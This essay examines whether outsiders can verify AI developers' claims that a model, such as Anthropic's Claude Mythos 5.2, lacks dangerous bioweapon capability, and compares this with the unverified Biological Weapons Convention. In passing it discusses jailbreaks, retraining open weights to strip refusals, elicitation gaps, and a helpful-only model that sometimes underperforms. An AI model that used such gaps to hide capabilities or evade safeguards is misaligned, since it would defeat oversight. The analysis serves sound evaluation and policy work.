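# Can outsiders verify that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability?

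## What would it mean to verify that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability?

An absence claim is a claim that a particular AI system cannot do a specific dangerous thing, or cannot do it above a stated level. AI developers make such claims when they release a model, often about biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of research. To verify one, somebody outside the company has to check it and find reasons to believe it beyond trust in the company.

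Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a claim of this kind in November 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

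A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Mythos 5.1, defines two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to *novel* weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. The CB-2 claim was therefore only that a well-funded team with the model still could not do the work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

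Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.2 came from a timed exercise in which teams used the model on research problems and submitted reports to graders (results reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought the task impossible within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

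Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards, agreed with the decision because the results were only modestly better than earlier ones, so it seemed unlikely that the model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also wanted to know what higher number *would* have triggered the threshold, and expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures: "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

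The agreement and the doubt are compatible because the agreement rests on comparing each model with the one before it. The last model fell short and this one is slightly better, so this one probably falls short too. That argument depends on the first judgement being right, and it fails when abilities jump from one model to the next. Here, the first judgement was itself uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic called the same verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

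### Capability, threshold and elicitation

A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, such as a time limit, a set of tools and an amount of human help. A threshold is the level at which a developer or regulator has decided the capability counts as dangerous.

Whoever chooses a threshold can also move it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can functionally substitute for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help and still not meet the new threshold. Anyone verifying that a model is "not CB-2" therefore needs to specify which version of the threshold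 they are using, since a new definition can change the result without any change to the model's parameters.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A test records only what the testers managed to elicit, and the difference between that and what someone else could get the model to do is called the elicitation gap. The best performance anyone has elicited on a task is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. If that lower bound reaches the threshold, this is enough to show that the capability is present. Showing that the capability is absent needs an upper bound below the threshold, meaning a level that nobody could get the model to exceed, but tests of behaviour supply the lower bound.

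One test of Mythos 5.1 illustrates the gap. The model received a set of RNA sequences with experimental scores, and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic compared it with 57 human participants, who had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers priced that token allowance at $50 and expert labour at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Readers can't tell from the card whether a bigger budget would have raised the model's score, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to increase the budget, publish scores at several budgets, or justify the one it chose.

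Even on that budget, Mythos 5.1 matched the top human performers. Anthropic did not count this as crossing CB-2, because it considers skill at sequence design necessary but not sufficient for that threshold. The claim that the model lacks the CB-2 capability therefore relies on exercises with human experts, who found few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, occasional misreadings of the literature and badly calibrated laboratory plans. The panel was small, and its three chemistry experts disagreed widely. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it zero.

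### Four claims that sound alike

People say that a model "can't" help with a weapon and mean at least four different things.

1. *It never learned.* The developer removed material on the subject before training (data filtering), so the knowledge never entered the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.
2. *The knowledge is gone.* The model did learn it, and the developer then altered the weights to take it out (unlearning).
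3. *It refuses.* The knowledge is there and usable, but the model's training or a separate filter blocks the answer.
4. *It falls short.* The model may have some of the ability, and no safeguard need stand in the way, but its best performance stays below a set level.

The claim that a model never learned something is about its training, so training records are relevant evidence even if nobody runs the model. But the claim doesn't rule out the capability, since a model that never read about a pathogen may still work out the answer to a question about it, or look it up. A claim that knowledge was removed fails if a little retraining brings it back. A claim that a model refuses dangerous requests implies that it has the capability, since there would otherwise be no reason to block it. That claim fails if there is even one reliable jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards).

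Anthropic judged that the model falls short of CB-2. Fable's safeguards add a separate claim, that the model will refuse certain requests, and refusals can change quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Ordinary users could then get more help with biology from a model that was already on the market.

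Refusals also make a capability shortfall harder to measure, because a model that declines a question scores the same as one that cannot answer it. For its red teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of a model, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspects that the weaknesses the experts saw were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished model, though it found similar weaknesses in both. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a different set of weights than the one the claim is about, and Anthropic says this mismatch modestly lowers its confidence.

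### Weights and deployed systems

A model's weights do nothing until someone runs them with instructions and a computing budget, perhaps with web search and laboratory software, and perhaps behind filters. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI agents as models combined with planning, memory, external tools and the ability to carry out complex workflows on their own. Tools tend to make a system more capable and safeguards tend to make it less so, which means that a claim about the weights may not hold for the deployed system, or vice versa. For example, the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a test of scientific research by agents, the same weights score 75.3% as Mythos and 74.6% as Fable, because Fable's safeguards intervene on some tasks.

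Tools can matter far more than that. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine weaknesses in a piece of software and set a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to find them. The model found all nine when it worked inside a pipeline with pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of exploits and a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs. Without the hand-built parts, it produced a confirmed crash for none of them and pointed to the right line of code for two. A tester who saw only the bare model would have reported that it lacked the capability, while testing only the full pipeline would have credited the model with skill that came from the other parts. The experiment covers one software target, and biology has slower and messier tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it is still ambiguous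 there whether a result reflects the model or its tools. Anthropic found that better prompting and tooling partly remedied the weaknesses it considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". That effort came from Anthropic and its testers, and an attacker's may differ.

A claim that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability must therefore specify the model's weights, the tools and budget available to it, and whether its safeguards are on. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't control the tools, budget or safeguards. Users can train the model to stop refusing requests and attach whatever tools they like. A claim that the model refuses dangerous requests then gives little assurance, and the other three kinds of claim have to hold for every system that anyone might build around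 the weights.

### Who counts as an outsider, and what they can see

Outsiders differ in what they can demand and why they want to know. An auditor usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. On biology, the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had only public evidence. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the CB-2 threshold, but found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of that claim.

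A regulator can compel developers to cooperate. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their availability. The United States acted faster and more crudely in June, as Riegler and colleagues recount. An export-control directive, reportedly prompted by a jailbreak, suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". The researchers had checked whether the models would refuse harmful requests, which left open what the weights could do without the safeguards.

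A rival company can buy access like any other customer, but others have reason to doubt its findings because it benefits from finding a flaw. A foreign state may have the most to lose from a false claim, but it will normally have the least access, because giving it the weights to inspect would mean giving it the model.

Access comes in three broad degrees. With black-box access, testers see only the model's outputs. They can vary their prompts, repeat their attempts and add tools, and one clear success proves that a capability is present. But someone with an ordinary account is testing Fable, not Mythos, so a failed attempt may show only that the safeguards work. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes all the weights and activations (activations are the numbers that pass through the network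 as it runs). Testers can then retrain the model to remove its refusals, search inside it for the relevant knowledge, and compare it with earlier versions if they have them.

An auditor may read a company's internal reports without having any access to the model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, rank this access to documents between black-box and grey-box. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a law implicitly depends on and the access that independent verifiers have. Each of the seven main laws and policies they examined had at least one claim that verifiers lacked the access to check. They rate California's SB-53, a disclosure law on catastrophic AI risk, as depending on access that no independent verifier currently uses at scale. These ratings involve judgement, and they are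 based on what verifiers can see under voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, so they leave out any access that the Commission's new powers may provide.

### The comparison with biological weapons

States have faced a similar problem under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 without a verification system. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for ...", or weapons and equipment for delivering them. The comparison is fair because the same equipment and knowledge serve peaceful and hostile ends. Fermenters that grow a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of work on the toxic components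 of snake venom. Both biological weapons and AI models are also harder to verify by counting than missiles are, because a culture regrows from a single vial and a model's weights can be copied like any other file. The BWC differs from AI thresholds in that it bans work according to its purpose, so a state may keep a lethal pathogen if it is working on a vaccine. A model that can do what CB-2 describes has crossed the threshold whatever its developer intended. A verifier of AI systems therefore does not need to establish the purpose of the work, but does have to establish what a system could do for people who have not yet tried to misuse it.

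## Why does the ban on biological weapons have no verification system?

Article II of the BWC gave each member nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy its biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, with no inspectors to observe. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) attribute the article's sparse wording to the fact that the United States had already promised to get rid of its biological weapons and no other government admitted having any such weapons or factories to make them.

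Inspectors would therefore have had almost nothing on record to count. But that doesn't explain why nobody could inspect a country that said it had no weapons, which is the harder case and the one more like an AI developer's claim that its system lacks a dangerous capability. Cold War politics explains more of it. Revill, Borrie and Lennane recount in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022) that the treaty came out of a brief détente between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did not then accept foreign inspectors on its soil.

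Instead of a verification system, the treaty offers two procedures for states that already suspect one another. Article V commits members to consult and cooperate over any problem. Article VI allows a member that believes another has broken the treaty to complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has. Neither article creates a body that could collect evidence, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action. States have seldom used Article V, and some delegates say that even asking for a consultation can seem accusatory. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating the alleged *use* of biological weapons, but it does not cover laboratories suspected of developing them.

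### The VEREX study

The 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme and to the BWC's lack of any way to detect one. In September 1991 the treaty's members set up a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group was open to all members and worked by consensus. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador, chaired its four sessions between March 1992 and September 1993.

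The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), to give VEREX its formal name, reproduces the mandate. Members wanted measures that "could determine" whether a state was doing any of the things that the treaty bans. The experts had to judge each measure by six criteria:

1. the amount and quality of the information it provides, and fails to provide
2. its ability to tell prohibited activities from permitted ones
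3. its ability to resolve ambiguities about compliance
4. the technology, materials, staff and equipment it needs
5. its financial, legal, safety and organisational implications
6. its effect on research, industry and commercial secrets

The first three are about whether a measure works, and the rest are about the burden it imposes. At their first session the experts listed 21 measures, twelve off-site and nine on-site. They later adjusted the list, but the original shows the range of measures they considered.

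| Where | Category | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Information monitoring | Following scientific publications; following national laws; figures on production, transfers and requests for transfers; sharing of information among states |
| Off-site | Data exchange | Declarations; notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site | Inspections | Sampling and identification; observation; auditing |
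| On-site | Exchange visits | International arrangements |
| On-site | Inspections | Interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling and identification; medical examination |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by personnel |

After evaluating the measures individually, the group assessed five combinations as examples of how to do the analysis. The experts stressed that they were not proposing any of these combinations as a verification system.

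1. Declarations, multilateral information sharing, satellite surveillance and visual inspection
2. All four kinds of information monitoring, plus exchange visits
3. A broad on-site inspection, with interviews, visual inspection, identification of key equipment, auditing and sampling
4. Declarations, multilateral information sharing and on-site visual inspection
5. Declarations and information monitoring

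The experts assumed that a combination of measures normally has the strengths and weaknesses of its parts added together, and looked for cases where it had more. For example, a state's declaration could give inspectors something to compare the site with, and their visit could check whether the declaration was true. The group found that some combinations would sharpen the focus of the information and improve its quality. But some weaknesses of the individual measures remained, and in some cases combining measures made them worse.

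The group agreed that nobody could rely on any single measure to determine whether a state was breaking the treaty. It also considered some measures "inherently not capable by themselves" of distinguishing prohibited from permitted work. (A satellite can photograph a building that contains fermenters, but not what is growing in them.) According to a paper that the group attached to its findings, many of the measures first required agreed lists of agents, which were difficult to construct.

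The experts nevertheless concluded that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees in enhancing confidence, through increased transparency", and that some of them would strengthen the Convention. Members had asked in the mandate what could *determine* whether a state was complying, which is a different question. Almost any measure that yields some information can enhance confidence without settling whether a particular state has a weapons programme.

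### From rolling text to composite text

In 1994 a special conference of BWC members considered the VEREX findings and created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Besides verification, its mandate covered definitions, better confidence-building measures (the yearly declarations that members exchange) and Article X, under which members promise to share biological materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

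From 1997 the delegates worked on a "rolling text", a draft with square brackets around any wording in dispute. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the negotiations, found more than 1,200 pairs of brackets in the last available version.

Tóth, who also chaired this group, tried to end the disputes with a 210-page compromise. He presented this "composite text" on 30 March 2001, according to *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001). The security nonprofit NTI says the draft protocol mainly aimed to provide more information about, and access to, facilities that a state could convert to weapons work. States hoped this transparency would deter violators by complicating their efforts.

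The protocol would have required each state to declare the facilities and activities most relevant to the Convention. A new international organisation would have analysed the declarations and sent staff on occasional "transparency visits" to randomly chosen declared sites. If a declaration left something unclear, other states could have asked about it in writing, then called a meeting, and if necessary sought a clarification visit. The protocol also provided for investigations of suspected violations, either at a facility or in the field, for example after a suspicious outbreak of disease. Without the protocol, states had only their voluntary declarations and Articles V and VI of the Convention.

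When the group met again in July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the composite text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson and colleagues. But in May, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had jointly called for negotiations to resume on the rolling text. Revill and colleagues report that most Western governments had by then replaced the word "verification" with softer phrases such as "enhancing confidence in BWC compliance".

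### The American objections

The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, the chief US negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley (2001), told the group that no amendment could fix the text because its underlying model did not suit biology.

That model was the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, which has declarations, routine inspections and a right to demand further inspections. Dando and Whitby (2025) note that Mahley returned to this concern in 2010, when explaining the decision. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons handle toxic and corrosive materials, so they need recognisable equipment, and economics limits their number. States can declare these factories, and inspectors can visit them repeatedly. If inspectors find an undeclared one, that alone is suspicious.

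Mahley argued that almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work. The United States had thousands of potentially relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. States would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat.

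Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 5,000 relevant sites, declares 50 of them and receives visits at 5 of the declared sites in a year. If it hid a weapons programme at a randomly chosen site, the chance of a visit to that site that year would be 1 in 1,000. In practice the chance would be lower, because a country hiding a programme would choose a site unlikely to be visited.

Pearson and colleagues, who supported the protocol, answered that the negotiators had written the criteria to pick out the most relevant sites, not to list every one. National surveys suggested manageable numbers: 30 to 50 in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. These figures don't contradict the American one, because they are counts of different things. If the declared sites really are the best suited to weapons work, a violator who avoids them is at a real disadvantage, having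 to build or convert something worse. But routine visits to declared sites still wouldn't find the programme. Only an investigation of the undeclared site could, and somebody would first need a reason to suspect it. Pearson and colleagues rated such investigations "high" for deterring violations and random visits "good", but these ratings are their own judgement.

Mahley went further, saying that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information". The statement contains no analysis to support this. Pearson and colleagues replied that inspections under *any* arms control treaty give information that is incomplete but can still be useful. They are right about this, because incomplete information about a suspicious site may be enough to justify a closer look or clear up a misunderstanding.

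They also pointed out that the United States had proposed a mandatory regime with short-notice on-site measures in 1994, and had joined 28 other states in 1998 in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. This doesn't refute the objections of 2001, since a government may change its mind. But American negotiators had also won cuts in the number of biodefence and production facilities that states would have to declare, which created some of the gaps that Mahley complained of.

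The objection about biodefence is harder to answer. Mahley argued that if states could leave much of their defensive work out of their declarations, a violator could hide a weapons programme in the undeclared part. But if states had to declare all of it, they would expose sensitive information about how they protect themselves. Pearson and colleagues considered the draft's safeguards adequate, but better safeguards don't remove this dilemma, because a violator may try to exploit any secrecy that defenders are allowed.

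Companies also worried about their secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it produces so efficiently. Mahley added that a company that exercised its right to withhold such information might look guilty, and that competitors or hostile governments could exploit this. During VEREX, though, the governments behind two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada and the other by the United Kingdom, reported that access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. Because friendly governments ran those trials, the results are weak evidence of what would happen if inspectors intended to steal secrets.

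Revill and colleagues quote a further explanation from Nikita Smidovich, who worked on the UN inspections in Iraq. Chemical companies accepted inspections under the CWC partly out of "historical guilt" over their industry's part in chemical weapons. The biotechnology industry felt no such guilt and never accepted intrusive inspections.

Some of the American objections had little to do with verification. Some delegations wanted the protocol to dissolve existing export-control arrangements, and at least one wanted to delete the protocol's references to confidential business information. Mahley refused to trade tools the United States already had for a new one.

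### "Cannot be verified" and "not worth the cost"

Mahley made two claims that are easy to confuse. He said that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, and that no modification would change this, which is a claim about what inspections can reveal. He also said that it was not "an instrument whose utility outweighs its risk". That is a judgement about whether the benefits justify the risks, and it could change with a better design or a government that weighed them differently.

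The second claim depends on the first. If inspections reveal nothing, any risk to secrets is too much. If they reveal a little, countries have to weigh that against the risk, and they will reach different answers. According to Mahley, the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant, and so the most to lose. A country with no such programme and a small drug industry would have received much the same information with far less risk to its secrets.

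Supporters of the protocol saw more benefit in it because they compared it with the treaty as it stood. Pearson and colleagues observed that without a protocol, governments have to rely on press reports and on intelligence estimates that tend to assume the worst. They cited the history of biological weapons before 1945, which shows that such misperceptions can lead states to start their own offensive programmes. If so, visits can be valuable even if they never catch a violator, because they let a compliant state show that it is complying. James Leonard, a former US ambassador, also thought the protocol imperfect but worth having. The State Department's publication of Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), quotes Leonard telling the same House subcommittee that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it.

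The claim that the ban "cannot be verified" is correct if verifying means proving that a country has no weapons programme, since VEREX had found no way to do that. But inspections might still add to what states already know, and Mahley did not show otherwise. The United States had a stronger case for saying that inspections were not worth the risk, though neither side could put numbers on the benefit or the risk.

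The supporters may also have overrated what they lost. Revill and colleagues think the negotiators were still "some way from agreement on a robust regime" when the talks collapsed, and that it is far from clear the composite text would have much improved confidence in compliance. The American rejection set off the collapse, but other major powers partly shared the American concerns, and the rejection may have spared some of those governments from having to object themselves.

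AI developers can refuse outsiders access to their models for either kind of reason, and the remedies differ. If no test can establish an upper bound on what a model can do, giving auditors the weights will not prove that the model lacks a dangerous capability, though it may be useful in other ways. Safer ways of giving access would help if the developer's concern is that the weights might leak or competitors might learn trade secrets.

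### The Working Group since 2022

BWC members did not seriously return to verification for 21 years. In 2022, their Ninth Review Conference decided to create a Working Group to strengthen the Convention "in all its aspects" (decision quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Verification was one of the group's several subjects, along with scientific advice, international cooperation and confidence-building measures.

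CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group could not adopt a final report in December 2025 and scheduled more sessions for 2026. By August it had ten working days left. According to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), delegations objected in the full meeting on the first day to wording they had already accepted informally. On verification, the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

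The talks had improved by the end of the week, when 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Almost all the remaining sub-paragraphs on verification had turned green after a Dutch facilitator borrowed language from the treaty's prohibitions. The percentage is only partly reassuring, because the first day had shown that progress on yellow text could be reversed, and the last few per cent of a negotiated text are usually the most difficult.

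The agreed sub-paragraphs also concern what future discussions of verification might cover. They do not set up declarations, visits or investigations like those in the composite text. Even if the group succeeded completely, members would have only a programme of further talks on verification. The group has more concrete plans for two other mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to support international cooperation.

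Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, praised the group's "huge progress" but warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reported that individual delegates were already wondering about other forums, and called the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious candidate. The protocol would suit investigations of alleged use better than searches for hidden programmes.

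The Working Group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. The group had not adopted a final report when the session began. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message on the opening day that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, and that AI is making the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain. Anything the group agrees will go to the next review conference, in 2027.

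### What do members mean by verification?

Members also disagree about what verification would mean. Between August 2020 and July 2021, researchers held 36 interviews about the BWC, 16 with people from national delegations and 20 with independent experts. The interviewees came from 20 countries. The researchers framed the interviews around "assurance", a less loaded word, and asked each person to define five related terms. Definitions of "verification" varied the most, and some contradicted each other.

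Some interviewees thought verification would have to provide concrete evidence that nothing illicit was happening, which they conceded is not technically feasible in biology. Others saw it as a way to increase transparency and confidence while accepting some uncertainty. Interviewees also disagreed about what inspectors would verify. Some thought it was only whether a state's declarations were accurate, others whether the state was complying with the treaty's prohibitions, and others whether it was meeting every obligation, including the duty to pass national laws. Several described verification as a process that never finishes, since a facility can change what it does after the inspectors leave.

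One delegation said the protocol negotiations had already settled the definition of verification. Another said some delegations exploit the ambiguity to confuse or antagonise others. The interviews were not a representative poll of BWC members, but they help explain the long dispute. The United States was right, under the strict definition, that nobody can verify the BWC, and no protocol could have changed that. Under the looser definition, the composite text would have provided some verification, and the argument in 2001 was about whether it was enough to justify the risks. Several interviewees said members still disagree about how much uncertainty they could accept.

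## What do voluntary declarations prove?

The BWC's members never agreed on inspections, but since 1987 they have exchanged yearly reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), on their laboratories, biodefence work and outbreaks of disease. These reports can't show that a state has no weapons programme, because a state that has one can leave it out. They may still be useful, depending on what they cover, who reads them and what other evidence readers can compare them with. The same is true of the safety documents AI developers publish about their own models.

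### What states report, and who reads it

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed on the first four confidence-building measures in 1986, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's work in biology. Representatives of 39 states settled the details the next year. In 1991 members added declarations on biodefence, laws, past programmes and vaccine plants, along with a form for states with nothing to declare. The list below follows the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

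| Form | What states report | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialise in permitted work related to the treaty | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence research and development | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | Efforts to get relevant research published | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986, dropped in 2011 |
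| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | 1991 |

No form has a question about a current weapons programme. Form F covers past programmes, and Form A covers laboratories that handle dangerous material for permitted purposes. A completed return is therefore a list of legitimate work, and readers have to infer that there is nothing else.

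States send their returns by 15 April to the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat in Geneva, which makes them available to the other members. The unit also sends reminders, publishes statistics and helps states fill in the forms, but members have not asked it to check whether the answers are true. According to the United Nations (2025) transcript of a Working Group meeting, the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". He presumably meant the binding declarations that inspectors check under the CWC.

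The public sees only the returns that a state agrees to publish, and in 2025 states restricted 65% of returns to other members. Other states have access to every return, so they could do the checking. But when the unit polled about 60 people at a workshop for national contact points, only 7% said they regularly read other states' returns. Another 34% sometimes did, 30% hardly ever did and 29% never did. They weren't a representative sample, but few people have more reason to read the returns. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists this lack of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation, restricted access and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

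Participation has improved. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members sent a return. CBW Events (2025) gives 106 returns for 2023 and 113 for 2024, the latter from about 60% of the members. By mid-August 2025 the unit had received 102 returns, 14 more than at the same point in 2024. The number of members that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in 2025.

Those 35 states should not be treated as suspects. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) reports that analyses consistently attribute missing returns more to a lack of staff and administrative capacity than to political resistance. The official who fills in the forms usually depends on other ministries for the information, and in many countries has no legal authority to demand it. An honest state may therefore submit a return with mistakes. If another state later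 finds a laboratory missing from the list, the cause may be deceit or a ministry's failure to supply the information.

### Two omissions

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the start, while running an enormous biological weapons programme. Its returns did not mention the programme, which Western governments learned about from a defector. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed, and Russia acknowledged past offensive work in its first Form F. American and British officials considered that account incomplete. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's returns don't document whether it destroyed the programme or converted it to peaceful use.

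The Soviet declarations were therefore worthless as evidence that no offensive programme existed. Before members added Form F in 1991, the forms had no question about offensive programmes, so a state could leave one out without giving a false answer.

The American case is less clear-cut. In September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, a *New York Times* article by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether it could be done. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified. Diplomatic sources said the United States had not declared these projects in its CBM returns, although the second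 part of Form A covers biodefence.

The government described all three projects as defensive and legal, though some arms control specialists doubted that this could be true of the bomb. If the government was right, one state had hidden an illegal programme and another had kept quiet about legal work that it considered sensitive, and other members saw nothing in either case. Finding an undeclared project doesn't show whether it is illegal or just sensitive. Mahley had raised this dilemma about biodefence as an objection to the protocol a few weeks earlier, and the American projects were an example of it.

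### A baseline for later evidence

Defenders of declarations can accept all of this and still argue that a declaration creates a baseline that later evidence can contradict. Suppose a satellite photograph or a defector reveals a high-containment laboratory in a country that has never declared anything. Other states learn only that the laboratory exists. But if the country has submitted a list of its laboratories every year and this one isn't on it, they can use the consultation procedure in Article V to ask about a specific discrepancy. The American projects were likewise more embarrassing because they arguably belonged on a declaration form.

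A state's successive declarations can also contradict each other. Smith and colleagues suggest that states use AI to check their own declarations for inconsistencies, such as an unexplained change in a laboratory's details, before submitting them. Other members could run the same comparison on the declarations they receive.

How much should a state's record reassure anyone if nothing has contradicted it? That depends on how likely a contradiction would have been to surface if the declarations were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden programme. If a programme of that kind would have a 20% chance of coming to light within ten years, then ten quiet years should lower the observer's estimate only to about 8%:

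$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90} \approx 0.08$$

If the chance of exposure were 90%, the same ten quiet years would lower the probability of concealment to about 1%. The declaration is identical in both cases, and the difference comes from how hard other people look and how much they can see. A baseline is therefore worth little when only 7% of its likely readers regularly open the file.

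### Declare, document and demonstrate

In *3D BIO*, biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos (2015) proposed a way to give declarations more support without waiting for a new treaty. States with both biodefence programmes and laboratories at the highest level of biological containment would form a voluntary "high-risk" group, a label that describes the kind of work they do and is not an accusation. They would develop common ways to *declare*, *document* and *demonstrate* their compliance, with reciprocal peer visits. Lentzos hoped that the group would gain experience of visits and build a capacity for inspection, and that members could later bring the arrangement into the treaty.

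The proposal drew on experiments already under way in Canada, Switzerland and the Czech Republic, which had written detailed accounts of how they enforce the ban at home. Such an account could include how often national inspectors visit laboratories, how many visits are unannounced and what happens after a violation. This gives a reader considerably more details to check against one another than a list of sites does.

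France tried out a peer review in Paris in December 2013. Experts from nine countries, including China, India and the United States, spent three days reviewing French rules for dangerous microbes, export controls and efforts to raise awareness among scientists. They also visited two laboratories, one at the Pasteur Institute, and talked to the researchers. The United States had taken a group of ambassadors around its biodefence campus at Fort Detrick the year before.

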